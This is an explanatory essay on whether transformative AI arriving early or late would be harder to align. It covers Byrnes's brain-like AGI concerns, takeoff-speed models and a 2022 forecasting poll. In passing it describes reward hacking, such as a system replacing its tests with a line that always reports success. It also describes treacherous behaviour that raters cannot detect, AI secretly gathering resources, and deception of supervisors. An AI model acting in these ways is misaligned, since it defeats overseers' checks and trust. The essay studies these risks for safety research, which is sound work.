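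Developers of AI in the new paradigm would have to specify in code what earns a reward, and systems that learn from rewards are good at finding gaps in the specification. One program that played Tetris paused the game indefinitely to avoid losing. A system that earns points when its software passes a set of tests can replace the tests with a line that always reports success. Language models made such failures seem outdated to many researchers, because a user can ask for help in plain English and the model will usually interpret the request as intended. Byrnes expects the problem to return with the new paradigm.

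Developers also train language models less strongly on feedback than they would have to train a brain-like system. Usually, people judge sample answers, and a second model learns to predict their judgments. Developers then train the language model to score well with the second model, with a penalty for moving too far from its pretrained state. If they train too strongly on these scores, the language model finds strange outputs that the second model overrates, such as one repeated word, and becomes less capable. Brain-like AGI would have no pretrained behaviour to stay close to, so rewards would have to build everything it could do. Byrnes expects strong training on a flawed reward to produce a capable agent with goals that nobody intended.

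Such a system would also keep learning while people used it, which would make it harder for a weaker, trusted AI to supervise. If it had spent six months developing a strategy for a new company, each decision would rest on everything it had learned about that company. The supervisor would have to go through most of the project to judge even one decision, so checking only one in a thousand would save little work.

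These problems apply to one particular design, and late AI might take another form, possibly one more transparent than a language model. Byrnes thinks a good reward function for brain-like AGI would look like readable code instead of an inscrutable trained model. He estimates that the human genome builds compassion and respect for norms into the brain with the equivalent of a few dozen to a few hundred lines of code, and he hopes researchers can find out what those lines are. Programmers could then choose an AI's basic drives directly, which is one reason he is less pessimistic than Yudkowsky. But nobody has written the code yet, and a readable reward function would not make the system's learned plans and beliefs any easier to read.

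Another late route would be whole brain emulation, which means copying a person's brain into software in enough detail that the copy thinks as the person did. *Superintelligence 27*, a reading group's summary of part of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, lists human values as a possible advantage of emulation but gives several reasons for doubt. An emulation might need to be more faithful to preserve someone's values than to do useful work. A modified copy would be harder to predict, and many humans are not very nice to begin with. Research on emulation could also lead to AI that borrows principles from the brain without copying any particular person, which is close to the design that worries Byrnes.

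Ryan Greenblatt, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, doubts that a new paradigm would make existing work obsolete. In a reply to *Foom & Doom 2*, he argues that language models and systems like MuZero are both forms of machine learning, and that many or most of the techniques he thinks about would transfer between them. His examples are training on human feedback, interpretability research (which studies what happens inside a model) and control methods (which limit the harm an untrusted AI can do). He also expects a reward-based system would probably include language models as components, so some of what they learn from text could carry over to the new paradigm.

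The effect of a late arrival depends heavily on how much earlier alignment work carries over to a new design. Suppose that aligning transformative AI takes 20 years of work, whether it comes from language models or a new design. If it comes from language models in 10 years, researchers will have done 10 years of relevant work by then. Now suppose that it comes from a new design in 20 years, and that researchers recognise the design only for the last 5. If a fifth of their earlier work carries over, they will have done the equivalent of 8 years, less than in the early case despite having twice the time. If four fifths carries over, they will have done the equivalent of 17. The less work carries over, the less researchers gain from a late arrival, and the stronger the case for positive dependence.

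Byrnes expects that if language models did become AGI, they would go on to invent the unfamiliar, more powerful paradigm. If so, people would have to deal with that paradigm whether AI came early or late, and the arrival date would reveal less about the total amount of alignment work. People would have advanced language models to help them, but Byrnes doubts that such models would be wiser than humans or better at coordinating.

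### Computing power in place of understanding

The argument for negative dependence also begins with a world where AI needs little new insight, but it treats the lack of insight as a danger:

1. People who build AI can use computing power to make up for what they don't understand.
2. AI that arrives early will have relied on this substitution more than AI that arrives late.
3. A system that its builders understand poorly needs more alignment work.

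The game of Go illustrates the trade-off between hardware and software. A Go program on a small computer needs good rules for choosing which moves to consider, but on a much larger computer it can play equally well with cruder rules because it can examine many more positions. *Superintelligence 27* shows this with hypothetical curves, each joining all the combinations of hardware and software that produce the same standard of play.

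In the chapter that it summarises, Bostrom applies the same reasoning to AI in general. The more hardware there is at a given time, the less understanding people are likely to need to build machine intelligence, and the more likely they are to use brute-force methods. He thinks both effects probably increase the danger. In a 2008 book chapter on AI as a global risk, Yudkowsky had similarly argued that more computing power makes it easier to combine techniques that work for reasons nobody understands, but does not obviously make the resulting AI safer.

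An extreme case would be to imitate evolution on a computer by generating vast numbers of programs, keeping the best performers, varying them and repeating. Someone with enough computing power might get an intelligent program this way without knowing how it worked or what goals it had.

The second premise is less secure than it looks, because AI can come early for several reasons. Suppose that each hardware gain doubles the computing power available and each software gain halves the computing power required, so that the two kinds of gain are interchangeable. Software gains stand for improvements in understanding. In the slow case, AI needs 20 gains in total, and the other cases each change one input:

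| Case | Hardware gains per year | Software gains per year | Gains needed | Arrival | Software gains by arrival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.5 | 0.5 | 20 | 20 years | 10 |
| Fast hardware | 1.5 | 0.5 | 20 | 10 years | 5 |
| Fast insight | 0.5 | 1.5 | 20 | 10 years | 15 |
| Easier target | 0.5 | 0.5 | 10 | 10 years | 5 |

In the last three cases, AI arrives after 10 years. Its builders understand less than in the slow case if computers improved quickly or AI required fewer gains than expected, and more if researchers had good ideas quickly. A forecaster who knew how many gains were needed, and was equally unsure how fast computers and research would progress, would on average learn nothing about the builders' understanding from the arrival date. But if the main uncertainty is how much insight AI requires, early arrival goes with less understanding, because it suggests that AI required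 less insight.

Better software and a better understanding of intelligence may still not make alignment easier. Software gains measure how efficiently people can build AI, which may have little to do with knowing how to give an AI the right goals. Engineers can find an improvement by trial and error without ever learning why it works. Even a deep discovery about intelligence could leave alignment as hard as before. In the scenario Byrnes fears, researchers work out how the brain learns but still have no reward function to put in their code.

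Christiano's original concern about prosaic AGI was much the same. He thought that people would not know how to align it and might build it without learning anything that made the problem more approachable. He was arguing for work on aligning prosaic AGI in advance, and did not compare it with later designs, which could leave people just as ignorant about alignment. His argument by itself therefore gives only limited support to negative dependence.

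### Steering a system that nobody understands

Developers may be able to steer an AI without understanding its inner workings, just as people trained dogs for thousands of years before anyone knew about neurons. This possibility was part of a long disagreement between Christiano and several researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded. The question was whether to focus on aligning "messy" AI, which comes out of a large automated search such as the training of a neural network, or on developing "principled" AI based on something like probability theory. Opacity adds little to the difficulty if developers can find a procedure that aligns messy systems whatever happens inside them. Without such a procedure, AI that arrives early through brute force could be extremely hard to align.

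Training on human feedback has partly succeeded in steering language models, making them much more helpful without anyone having to understand their internal calculations. Byrnes explains why it works and where it could fail by dividing a pretrained model's possible behaviour into three kinds. Some is good and would stay good if circumstances changed. Some looks good but would turn into betrayal given an opportunity. The rest is incoherent, bad-tempered or otherwise useless.

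Suppose, for illustration, that 45% of a model's behaviour is reliable, 5% is treacherous and 50% is useless. People who rate the model's answers can recognise the useless behaviour, and training on their ratings removes it. They can't tell reliable behaviour from treacherous behaviour, because both look good at the time, so those shares double to 90% and 10%. Training has made the model much more useful but has left the ratio of reliable to treacherous behaviour at nine to one. On Byrnes's account, that ratio comes from human text. People who write kindly to each other are usually not preparing a betrayal, so a model that imitates them usually won't be either.

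A system without this inheritance could start with the first two shares reversed. The same feedback would then leave 90% of its behaviour treacherous, and the raters would see nothing wrong. Nobody can look inside either system to find out which kind of behaviour it has, and this opacity is dangerous in both but far more so in the second. The argument for negative dependence is therefore much weaker if early AI comes from brute-force imitation of human text than if it comes from brute-force search for reward.

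Byrnes's view is useful evidence here because he thinks most alignment researchers are far too optimistic about future AI. Yet he agrees with them that language models were generally not scheming against their users, especially before developers began using large-scale reinforcement learning.

### When reinforcement learning outweighs human text

The language model that becomes transformative may have gone through much more reinforcement learning than its predecessors. In one common method, a model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, such as maths or coding problems, and training reinforces the attempts that succeed. This selects for any behaviour that passes the check. If this selection makes treacherous behaviour three times as likely relative to reliable behaviour, the example's nine-to-one ratio of reliable to treacherous behaviour falls to three to one, and a quarter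 of the model's behaviour is treacherous.

Long tasks could make the problem worse. The internet contains many short explanations and finished products, but relatively few step-by-step records of someone working on a project for months. Developers may therefore have to rely more on rewards to train models for such tasks, because there is less for the models to imitate. The rewards are also less informative, because a good final result reveals little about how the model behaved along the way.

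Byrnes compares this to an exchange rate, with developers giving up reliability to gain competence. They can reduce the loss to some extent by fixing bugs like those in some early training tasks, which let models succeed by cheating, and by using other AI systems to help check the work. Byrnes does not know whether they could ever eliminate the loss, since an AI with almost any assignment might do it better by secretly gathering resources.

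If transformative AI came early, from a language model, that could itself be evidence that rewards had shaped much of its behaviour. It would be if imitation alone cannot take AI far beyond what people already know, and language models become transformative only if reinforcement learning works unusually well. In that world, today's models would be a misleadingly reassuring guide to the transformative ones. Byrnes goes further. He thinks that if developers can turn language models into AGI at all, they will probably do it by removing what keeps current models from being badly misaligned.

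This outcome is far from certain. In 2025, Byrnes thought that reinforcement learning mostly made some of a model's existing patterns more common than others, and that it made relatively few changes to the model's weights compared with pretraining. If this remains true at much larger scales, a model could become far more capable while its motives still came largely from human text. But Byrnes presents his view as a rule of thumb that could stop holding, and his proof example can't settle the question because it concerns capability, not motives.

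Whether later transformative AI would be harder or easier to align depends on how much of an early system's behaviour would still come from human text. If most of it did, early AI would have an advantage that a later design built on rewards would probably lack, and the dependence would be positive, with later AI harder to align. If rewards had replaced most of the influence of human text, early AI would have the same basic problem as the later design, and its builders might understand that problem less well. The dependence would then be close to zero, or negative if the later paradigm let people read and choose an AI's basic drives.

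## Theoretical arguments from the speed of progress near the end

The first transformative AI will probably not be the most capable AI that anyone builds, and researchers will have to align its successors as well. Researchers can study and use each generation before a stronger one arrives if progress to those successors takes several years, but they mostly can't if it takes a few months. The arrival date therefore also matters if it helps predict the speed of takeoff. A slow takeoff could make up for some of the time lost to an early arrival, while a fast one would make an early arrival even more dangerous.

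### What researchers could do during a slow takeoff

Some alignment research requires a capable AI system to study. For example, nobody can test whether a method stops an AI from deceiving its supervisors until an AI can deceive them. In a long takeoff, researchers would have such systems for years before much stronger ones arrived. They could demonstrate failures to sceptical developers, test remedies and hand part of the research over to the systems themselves.

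One plan is to have each generation of AI help align the next. Suppose researchers need nine months to check a new model well enough to trust it with this job, and takeoff runs through six generations. A six-year takeoff leaves a year for each generation, which is enough. An 18-month takeoff leaves three months, so the fourth generation would arrive just as researchers finished checking the first.

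Cotton-Barratt and Ord, writing for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argue that people who can influence takeoff should generally push for a slow one, because it may leave much more time for safety work. They also argue that safety researchers should generally prepare for a fast takeoff, because so little safety work would get done in that case that any additional work would matter more.

Extra time with AI systems helps only if their faults become visible. If ten faults could each be fatal and experiments on weaker systems can reveal only eight, researchers would have to find the other two by different means, such as a mathematical theory of what happens inside the system. AI assistants could also come too late to help with alignment. If AI becomes good at alignment research only when it becomes good at building better AI, takeoff will already be under way. But AI that could do half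 of the work in both fields would be useful before then, and a developer could choose to use more of it for alignment.

### Altman's case for early arrival and slow takeoff

In a 2023 essay on OpenAI's plans for AGI, its chief executive, Sam Altman, sorted possible futures into four groups, according to whether AGI comes soon or late and whether takeoff is slow or fast. In a passage reproduced in *Sam Altman Planning for AGI and beyond*, he wrote that many people at OpenAI considered short timelines with a slow takeoff the "safest quadrant". He thought short timelines would make coordination easier and, by leaving less compute overhang, make a slow takeoff more likely. A slow takeoff would give people more time to solve the safety problem by experiment. Altman also cautions, in the essay on OpenAI's website, that the company expects the final stages of the transition to be fast even if it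 starts slowly.

Two writers on the forum LessWrong reconstructed the argument later that year. Neither worked at OpenAI or fully agreed with Altman. They pointed out that late arrival with an equally slow takeoff would be even better, since researchers would have just as much time during takeoff and more time before it. The case for short timelines therefore depends on early arrival making a slow takeoff more likely. It also depends on time during takeoff being worth more than time before it, because otherwise the years lost before takeoff could outweigh the months gained during it.

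The claim about coordination reflected the situation in 2023. Only a handful of companies were at the frontier, all of them Western, and most acknowledged that AI could be dangerous. Training also needed so much computing power that nobody could easily hide it. This advantage for coordination has probably shrunk. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, cited an estimate that the best Chinese models were about seven months behind the best American ones. Trying to make AI arrive sooner can also damage coordination. A commenter on Altman's essay thought that the release of ChatGPT had shortened timelines and made the race between companies much worse.

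The value of research time during takeoff is hard to measure. If faster progress gives researchers a year less before takeoff and six months more during it, they break even when a month during takeoff is worth two months before. Experiments on powerful systems might well be that valuable. But *Are short timelines actually bad?*, a 2023 post that tentatively sides with Altman, points out that research is quite serial, since results build on earlier ones. Researchers trying to understand the inner workings of models were then studying some small enough to run on a laptop, and would have gained little from waiting for larger ones. According to the post, language models were also already capable enough for useful experiments on deception, so some of the valuable period had begun.

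### When computing power piles up

The overhang argument concerns how quickly developers can scale up a method once they have found it. Suppose computing power per dollar doubles every two years. If a company finds the method in 2030, when training with it takes all the computing power the company can afford, it has to wait two years for each further doubling. If nobody finds the method until 2040, the same money buys 32 times as much computing power, and the company can go almost directly from its first success to a run 32 times as large.

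A commenter on Altman's essay objected that companies in 2023 could still have spent far more on computing power than they did. Had AGI arrived then, they could have bought or borrowed many more chips and scaled it up quickly, so very short timelines would have come with a large overhang.

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as an overhang. Altman's supporters mean the hardware that accumulates while people wait. The commenter meant the extra hardware that developers could get by spending more. A third kind of overhang comes from software. The first AGI might use computing power inefficiently, and if AI then found much more efficient methods, the hardware already in use would support far more capable systems. Early arrival reduces the first kind of overhang but can increase the second. Its effect on the third depends on how inefficient the first successful method is.

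The amount by which companies could increase their spending also changes over time. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) allows for a significant chance that growth in computing power and other inputs will soon slow as companies run into limits on chip production, investment and energy. A company close to those limits can't suddenly multiply its spending. The overhang could therefore be large if AI arrives while spending can still rise a lot, smaller if it arrives when companies are spending nearly all they can, and large again if a new method appears much later.

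Late arrival matters most for the kind of AI that Byrnes expects, because a brain-like method might be cheap to train. Developers could then switch enormous numbers of chips from older models to the new method as soon as it worked. In that case, late arrival would bring a fast takeoff of AI with an unfamiliar design.

### Why early arrival might bring a fast takeoff

Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project has argued for the opposite link. He thinks the arrival date depends mainly on how much computation it takes to train AGI. If it takes little, AGI arrives sooner, and progress from today's systems to AGI is also faster because the gap between them is smaller.

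Forecasters often measure the distance to AGI in effective compute, which is the computation used in training, adjusted for improvements in software. Suppose effective compute grows tenfold a year for five years, then tenfold every two years as spending slows. AGI arrives in year 3 if it needs 1,000 times today's effective compute, and in year 13 if it needs a billion times today's. Suppose also that AI can do a fifth of all cognitive tasks when it is two thirds of the way to AGI, measured in factors of ten. It reaches that point in year 2 in the easy case, one year before AGI, and in year 7 in the hard case, six years before AGI.

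The example assumes that the final stretch is larger when the total increase is larger, which may be wrong. If the final stretch always takes a hundredfold increase, it lasts two years in the easy case and four in the hard one, and the difference is due only to slower spending. Nobody knows how long the final stretch is. In a report for Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson defines takeoff speed by the time between AI that could readily do 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could do all of them. His best guess, according to *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff*, is that AI that could do all of them needs 10,000 times as much effective compute as AI that could do 20%.

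Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* describes as "hand-wavy" the evidence for Davidson's guess about how much more computation AI would need to go from doing a fifth of human jobs to doing all of them. The brains of more and less intelligent people differ in computing power by less than a factor of ten, which suggests a small increase. GPT-4 used about 100 times as much computation as GPT-3, and the resulting improvement was arguably smaller than going from a fifth of jobs to all of them, which suggests a larger one. Davidson's range runs from a factor of ten to a factor of a billion.

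Forethought reaches the same conclusion as Kokotajlo by looking at how AI could improve itself. AI could help produce better AI by writing better software, designing better chips or building more chip factories. Developers can try a software improvement without building anything, while a new factory takes years. Forethought expects AI to take over the faster kinds of work first. An early takeoff would then probably rely on software improvements alone, while a late one would be more likely to depend on chip production.

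The arrival date is evidence about takeoff speed if software improvements might run out. If these improvements are enough to take AI from human level to superintelligence, a fast takeoff can begin as soon as AI can do software research. If they are not, the large changes must wait for chip design and production, so they come later and more slowly. The argument is weaker if arrival means the full automation of AI research, the milestone Forethought uses for its scenarios. By that point AI would be improving its own software whatever the year, so the date would provide less evidence of whether those improvements would continue.

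### Gradual progress and an earlier date

In *Arguments about fast takeoff* (2018), Christiano argues that progress toward AGI will be gradual. Cruder versions of a technology are easier to build, and he expects cruder versions of AGI to have almost as large an impact as AGI itself, so they should transform the world first. He thinks this reasoning has a very good historical record, with nuclear weapons the biggest exception. He defines a slow takeoff as one in which the economy doubles within some four-year period before it doubles within any one-year period.

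Despite its name, this kind of takeoff can make AGI arrive sooner, because the cruder systems that precede it speed up research. Suppose AGI needs 20 years of research at today's pace. If AI doesn't help until the end, AGI arrives in year 20. If AI leaves the pace unchanged for eight years, doubles it for the next four and quadruples it after that, AGI arrives in year 13. Davidson likewise found that timelines became shorter when he counted the work done by AI systems less capable than AGI.

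Kokotajlo accepts this effect and still expects early arrival to go with a fast takeoff. An example shows how both can be true. Suppose AGI needs either 10 or 40 years of research at today's pace, with equal probability, and that gradual progress cuts the wait by 30%:

| Research needed | Arrival if progress is abrupt | Arrival if progress is gradual |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 10 years | 7 years |
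| 40 years | 40 years | 28 years |

In each row, transformative AI arrives sooner if progress is gradual. Suppose that progress is abrupt in 80% of the worlds that need little research and gradual in 80% of those that need a lot. The average wait is 16 years if progress is abrupt and about 24 if it is gradual. Someone who learned that progress would be gradual should therefore expect transformative AI later, even though making progress more gradual would make it arrive sooner in any given world.

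Yudkowsky objected in 2021 that describing a slow takeoff as faster progress was misleading, since people who expect a slow takeoff usually also expect AI to have its large impact later. But Christiano was describing the effect of gradual progress when other things stay the same, whereas people's overall views also differ on how much work AGI needs.

The choice of milestone also matters. Karnofsky defined transformative AI by its effects, which in Christiano's slow-takeoff scenario could come years before AGI, meaning AI that can do every job. A forecaster who dates arrival by those effects will therefore find more futures with early arrival and a slow takeoff than one who dates it by AGI.

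### What takeoff models report

The AI Futures Project has published figures for takeoff speed by arrival date. Its December 2025 model first predicts when AI will be able to do all of a company's coding, by extrapolating the length of the coding tasks that AI can complete. It then predicts how quickly AI will improve at "research taste", the ability to choose research directions, select experiments and learn from them. Finally, it predicts AI progress from there to superintelligence.

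Whether takeoff is fast depends largely on whether progress can keep accelerating through better research taste alone. The model measures this with a ratio, b. Each time AI doubles the speed of AI research, the next doubling takes b times as long as the last. If the first doubling takes six months and b is 0.7, five doublings take about 17 months. If b is 1.2, they take about 45 months. Takeoffs in the model are faster than in these examples because computing power also grows and coding automation continues to help.

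The median value of b is 1.2, so each doubling takes longer than the last. It is below 1 in 38% of simulations and below 0.7, roughly the value in the group's earlier and more aggressive takeoff model, in 17%. The project defines a superhuman coder as one that is as productive as a company with 30 copies of every programmer, all as good as its best and working 30 times as fast. Among simulations that produce a superhuman coder in 2027, 35% have a b below the earlier model's value. Early arrival thus roughly doubles the chance of a very fast takeoff in this model, though most early takeoffs are still slower than that.

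The AI Futures Project gives two reasons why an earlier arrival date goes with a faster takeoff. First, some inputs increase the effect of automation both before and after AI takes over coding, so they make the date earlier and the takeoff faster. Second, the forecasters assumed a correlation between how quickly AI improves at coding and how quickly it improves at research taste. The increase from 17% to 35% therefore partly reflects their own assumption and can't count as independent support for Kokotajlo's argument.

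Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, has doubts about this result. He trusts the model less on takeoff than on timelines, and part of him expects an extremely fast takeoff if AI arrives late. By then vast amounts of computing power will be available, and the first methods to succeed will probably use it inefficiently, leaving plenty of room for quick gains.

The group's August 2026 update simulates the training runs that developers need before they can benefit from better software. This makes takeoff somewhat slower and very fast takeoffs less common, so the December figures may overstate how short an early takeoff would be. Brendan Halstead, who joined the forecast for this update, also adjusted his simulated takeoffs by hand. He gave a quarter of them a minimum length of six months, to allow for delays that the model omits, and capped many at two, five or ten years, because the model also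 omits AI's effect on hardware production. Both changes reduce the variation in takeoff length, so there is less variation for the arrival date to predict.

Halstead then reweighted complete simulations to combine these changes with his own forecast of when AI would take over coding. This keeps the model's link between date and takeoff.

*A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), from METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, is meant to model only timelines, not takeoff, because it treats coding and research taste as a single skill. It notes that takeoff could be faster if superhuman research taste makes AI development far more efficient.

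### Difficulty, time and labour

A fast takeoff, like an early arrival, can make failure more likely without making alignment harder. Suppose alignment needs 20 years of work at today's pace and transformative AI arrives in five years, leaving 15 years of work to do. If AI assistants then raise the pace fivefold, researchers can just finish during a three-year takeoff, but a six-month takeoff gives them time for only two and a half years' worth of that work.

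Most arguments about takeoff concern when the real deadline falls and how much human and AI labour goes into alignment before then. If early arrival tends to bring a fast takeoff, the chance of success rises more steeply with the arrival date, even if the date and the difficulty are independent. A forecaster who has already lowered the chance of success because researchers would have less help from AI would be double-counting if they also raised their estimate of alignment's difficulty for the same reason.

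Takeoff speed affects alignment difficulty if a sudden jump in capabilities changes the problem researchers have to solve. When capabilities rise gradually, a method that works on one generation may need only small repairs for the next. After a jump, researchers may need a method that works on the first attempt on a far more capable system, with no intermediate systems to test it on. If this raises the work required from 20 years to 30, and such jumps are more common when AI arrives early, then arrival date and difficulty are negatively dependent.

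But a low training requirement also makes it more likely that current methods are enough to build transformative AI, and AI built with those methods may be easier to align because it learns from human text. A low requirement could thus make alignment easier through the design of AI, but harder through a faster takeoff. Kokotajlo's argument therefore supports a link between early arrival and failure more strongly than a link between early arrival and hard alignment.

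### What a deliberate slowdown would change

In Kokotajlo's argument, a later arrival date is evidence of a slower takeoff, but this does not imply that delaying AI would slow takeoff. Suppose that AI with a low training requirement would arrive in 2030 and take off within a year, while AI with a high requirement would arrive in 2045 and take five years. If governments hold back the low-requirement AI until 2045, they gain 15 years for alignment research but not the five-year takeoff. Takeoff might last only a few months, because the requirement would still be low and hardware would have improved.

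Altman's argument, by contrast, requires early arrival to cause a slower takeoff. If early arrival were merely a sign of a slow takeoff, that would be no reason to hurry. His supporters have to show that pushing ahead uses up enough of the overhang to lengthen takeoff, and that the time gained during takeoff is worth more than the time lost before it.

The effect of changing the pace of AI progress depends on what speeds up or slows down. A halt to large training runs adds less to the overhang if it also limits chip production. Companies could also slow progress by publishing fewer of their discoveries, which would not necessarily leave chips idle. A commenter on *Sam Altman's chip ambitions undercut OpenAI's safety* treated cheaper hardware, higher spending and better algorithms as separate ways to speed up AI.

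Altman's attempt to raise money for chip manufacturing drew criticism on these grounds. A commenter on his 2023 essay asked why someone worried about an overhang would want more computing power, and suspected that the overhang argument was a rationalisation. If developers used new chips immediately, the stock of unused hardware need not grow, but AI would probably arrive sooner. If a halt or a shortage of ideas left the chips idle, they would add to the overhang.

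A commenter on *Are short timelines actually bad?* thought it much more valuable to slow progress right before systems become very dangerous than to slow it earlier. Researchers would then spend the extra time with the systems they most need to study. OpenAI's essay also said that coordination among developers to slow down at critical moments would probably be important, and suggested that the most advanced projects might agree to limit how fast they increase the computing power used for new models.

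Since August 2026, the AI Futures Project's forecasts have assumed that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, so a late arrival in its simulations means that AI was hard to build. Comparing early and late arrivals therefore cannot by itself show the effect of a policy that slows development. To estimate that effect, users have to add the slowdown to the model, which the updated version allows for policies that reduce the computing power available for AI development.

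## Forecasts of catastrophe conditional on the arrival date

Arguments about paradigms and takeoff speeds point in both directions, and anyone estimating the risk has to weigh them together. A conditional forecast expresses the result as the probability of catastrophe if AGI arrives in a given period, with a separate probability for each period. Each probability covers every possible cause of catastrophe, including too little time, a fast takeoff and careless developers as well as hard alignment.

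### Lifland's question

In *Forecasting thread*, Eli Lifland (2022) asked readers of the Effective Altruism Forum and LessWrong how likely AI would be to cause an existential catastrophe if AGI arrived before 2025, between 2025 and 2030, in the 2030s, between 2040 and 2060, or later. Lifland, now a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, knew of many surveys about AI risk and about timelines, but of none about how the risk varies with the timeline.

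His own answers were 65%, 60%, 55%, 50% and 45%, from the earliest window to the latest. He described them as a very rough translation of his intuitions, which started from three ways in which things could go well:

- Alignment turns out not to be very hard, and common-sense precautions are enough (10%).
- Researchers solve it through difficult technical work, probably with a lot of help from weaker AI systems in aligning stronger ones (20%).
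- Researchers do the same difficult work, but governments and developers also slow down, which gives them a long time with systems that are useful to study and not yet too dangerous (20%).

Lifland thought the date would make little difference if alignment was easy. If success depended mainly on technical work, a later date would probably help, because researchers would have more time and the field could grow. He was less sure how much it would help, since under some assumptions a later arrival means less time with powerful systems. He was also unsure whether delay would make a coordinated slowdown more likely. By then the leading companies might care less about alignment, but there would probably have been more warning shots (alarming incidents that stop short of catastrophe). He concluded that timelines matter "a fair bit but not an overwhelming amount".

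These reasons concern the time available, the size of the field and the behaviour of developers. Lifland gave no reason to expect alignment itself to take less work in one window than in another.

### What the other respondents answered

About forty people answered for each window. Daniel Kokotajlo voted twice by accident, because he had not realised that the two forums shared one poll, and "Sharmake" and "Sharmake Farah" look like a second pair of accounts. Counting each pair once leaves 38 to 41 answers per window:

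| AGI arrives | Lifland | Greenblatt | Kokotajlo | Pope | Median of the poll |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2025 | 65% | 73% | 95% | 7% | 86% |
| 2025–2029 | 60% | 53% | 90% | 6% | 72% |
| 2030–2039 | 55% | 41% | 75% | 5% | 65% |
| 2040–2059 | 50% | 30% | 50% | 4% | 45% |
| 2060 or later | 45% | 28% | 50% | 4% | 31–34% |

The last median depends on which of the two Sharmake answers one keeps, 21% or 40%.

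Ryan Greenblatt's and Kokotajlo's estimates both fell by 45 percentage points from the earliest window to the latest. Most of Greenblatt's drop came before 2040, while Kokotajlo's estimate for the 2030s was still 75%. Quintin Pope, an alignment researcher who is far less worried than either, gave single-digit estimates for every window, but his estimate still fell by more than two fifths, a larger proportion than Lifland's.

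Among the 31 people who answered all five questions, the medians fell from 85% to 75%, 63%, 46% and about 35%, so the decline did not occur only because different people answered for different windows. Of the 34 who answered for both the earliest and the latest window, 32 gave a lower figure for the latest. The two exceptions were matthew.vandermerwe and sbowman. The first gave 28% for before 2025, 36% for 2025–2029 and 63% for after 2060. The second started at 25%, dropped to 15% for the 2030s and then rose to 45%. Neither explained the rise in the thread.

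This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The 32 respondents chose to answer on two forums whose readers think about AI risk far more than most people do. Many of them probably relied on the same argument, that less time is worse, so their answers are not 32 independent pieces of evidence for it. The poll also capped answers at 99%. Five people reached that cap for the earliest window, and their curves might have been steeper without it.

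A reader asked which definition of AGI Lifland had in mind, and nobody replied. If AI can do most office work by 2029 but does not clearly surpass people at everything until 2041, one respondent would date its arrival to the 2020s and another to the 2040s. They could therefore answer differently while imagining the same future. The definition also affects the level of risk. When another reader asked whether misaligned AGI would always cause an existential catastrophe, Lifland replied that the first misaligned AGI might not, especially if "AGI" meant something fairly weak.

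### The Metaculus question and later forecasts

In October 2022 Lifland's question became the Metaculus question *How does the level of existential risk posed by AGI depend on its arrival time?* (2022). A November 2025 copy of the page shows 50%, 50%, 28%, 16% and 15% for nearly the same five windows. These figures appear under the heading "My Prediction", with no number of forecasters and no community label, so they might be one user's answers or values that the site filled in. They are therefore not evidence that a wider group agreed with the poll.

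The question closes in 2125, but the outcome can never show whether forecasters were right about how the risk changes with the arrival date. AGI will arrive in at most one window, and the forecasts for the others will lapse, as those for arrival before 2025 already have. If the catastrophe happens, it may leave no survivors to score the remaining forecast.

The 2022 answers are also out of date. Arrival in 2029 was about seven years away then and is about three years away now. Researchers have done four more years of work, and respondents have had time to observe the behavior of much more capable language models. No forecast from 2025 or 2026 appears to answer the same question for several arrival dates, though a few answer part of it.

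The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports forecasts from a standing panel of experts. If AI capabilities advance rapidly by 2030, the median expert gives a 10% chance of an AI-related catastrophe by 2100 and a 15% chance of a catastrophe from any cause. A catastrophe means that more than 10% of the people alive at the start of a five-year period die by its end. This excludes futures in which people survive but permanently lose control, which most definitions of existential catastrophe include. AI could also advance rapidly by 2030 without reaching AGI, so the 10% is not directly comparable with any row of Lifland's poll.

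Will Aldred (2024) wrote a Metaculus question on whether humans will go extinct within five years of AGI, and the forecast was 2% in a November 2025 copy. In Lifland's poll, Aldred had put the probability of existential catastrophe at 75% for arrival in the 2030s. Much of this gap could come from the difference in outcome, because extinction within five years is only one form of existential catastrophe. Some of it probably comes from who answered. Forecasters also have little to gain from predicting extinction, since no one would survive to reward a correct forecast. The Metaculus question has a single forecast for all arrival dates, so it does not show how the risk varies with the arrival date.

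In a pilot survey that did specify an early date, METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute asked 8 experts and 10 superforecasters (people with unusually good forecasting records) what would follow if AI matched top human researchers on AI research tasks by 2027. Among other things, participants estimated the probability that the rate of AI progress would then more than triple. Their answers bear on whether early arrival would lead to a fast takeoff, which is only one way an early date could lead to catastrophe.

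The best evidence on the slope is therefore still the 2022 poll, and its level should carry much less weight than its direction.

### Why a falling curve does not reveal the sign

In the race model, risk falls with later arrival even when alignment difficulty is independent of the date. Counting from September 2022 to the middle of each window, arrival in 2025–2029, in the 2030s and in 2040–2059 leaves about 5, 12 and 27 years. With a median of 24 years of work and no correlation, the model gives a 90% chance of failure for the first window, 72% for the second and 46% for the third. Kokotajlo's answers for the same windows were 90%, 75% and 50%. A decline as steep as his can therefore arise without any dependence between date and difficulty.

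The model no longer matches Kokotajlo's forecast for the latest window. The modeled chance of failure drops to 26% for arrival in 2075, while his estimate stays at 50%. He may have thought that very late AI would be harder to align, or that some futures end badly no matter how much time researchers have.

Lifland's curve is much flatter. Reproducing it in the same model without any correlation requires uncertainty so wide that the 68% range for the work runs from about two and a half weeks to 12,000 years, which is implausible. A nearly flat curve can also come from strong positive dependence, or from a large share of futures in which extra time does not decide the outcome. Lifland's reasons fit the second explanation better, because he expected the date to make little difference where alignment is easy and wasn't sure that delay would help coordination.

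In answers to an earlier set of questions on LessWrong in 2020, Kokotajlo put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AGI at 53% if the existing alignment researchers carried on, and at 93% if they all stopped. When a reader questioned the gap, he stood by the 93% but thought the 53% might have been too optimistic. The problem is equally hard in both cases, so the gap comes from the amount of research alone. Someone who thinks research matters this much should expect a large difference in risk between early and late arrival simply because more research will have been done by the later date.

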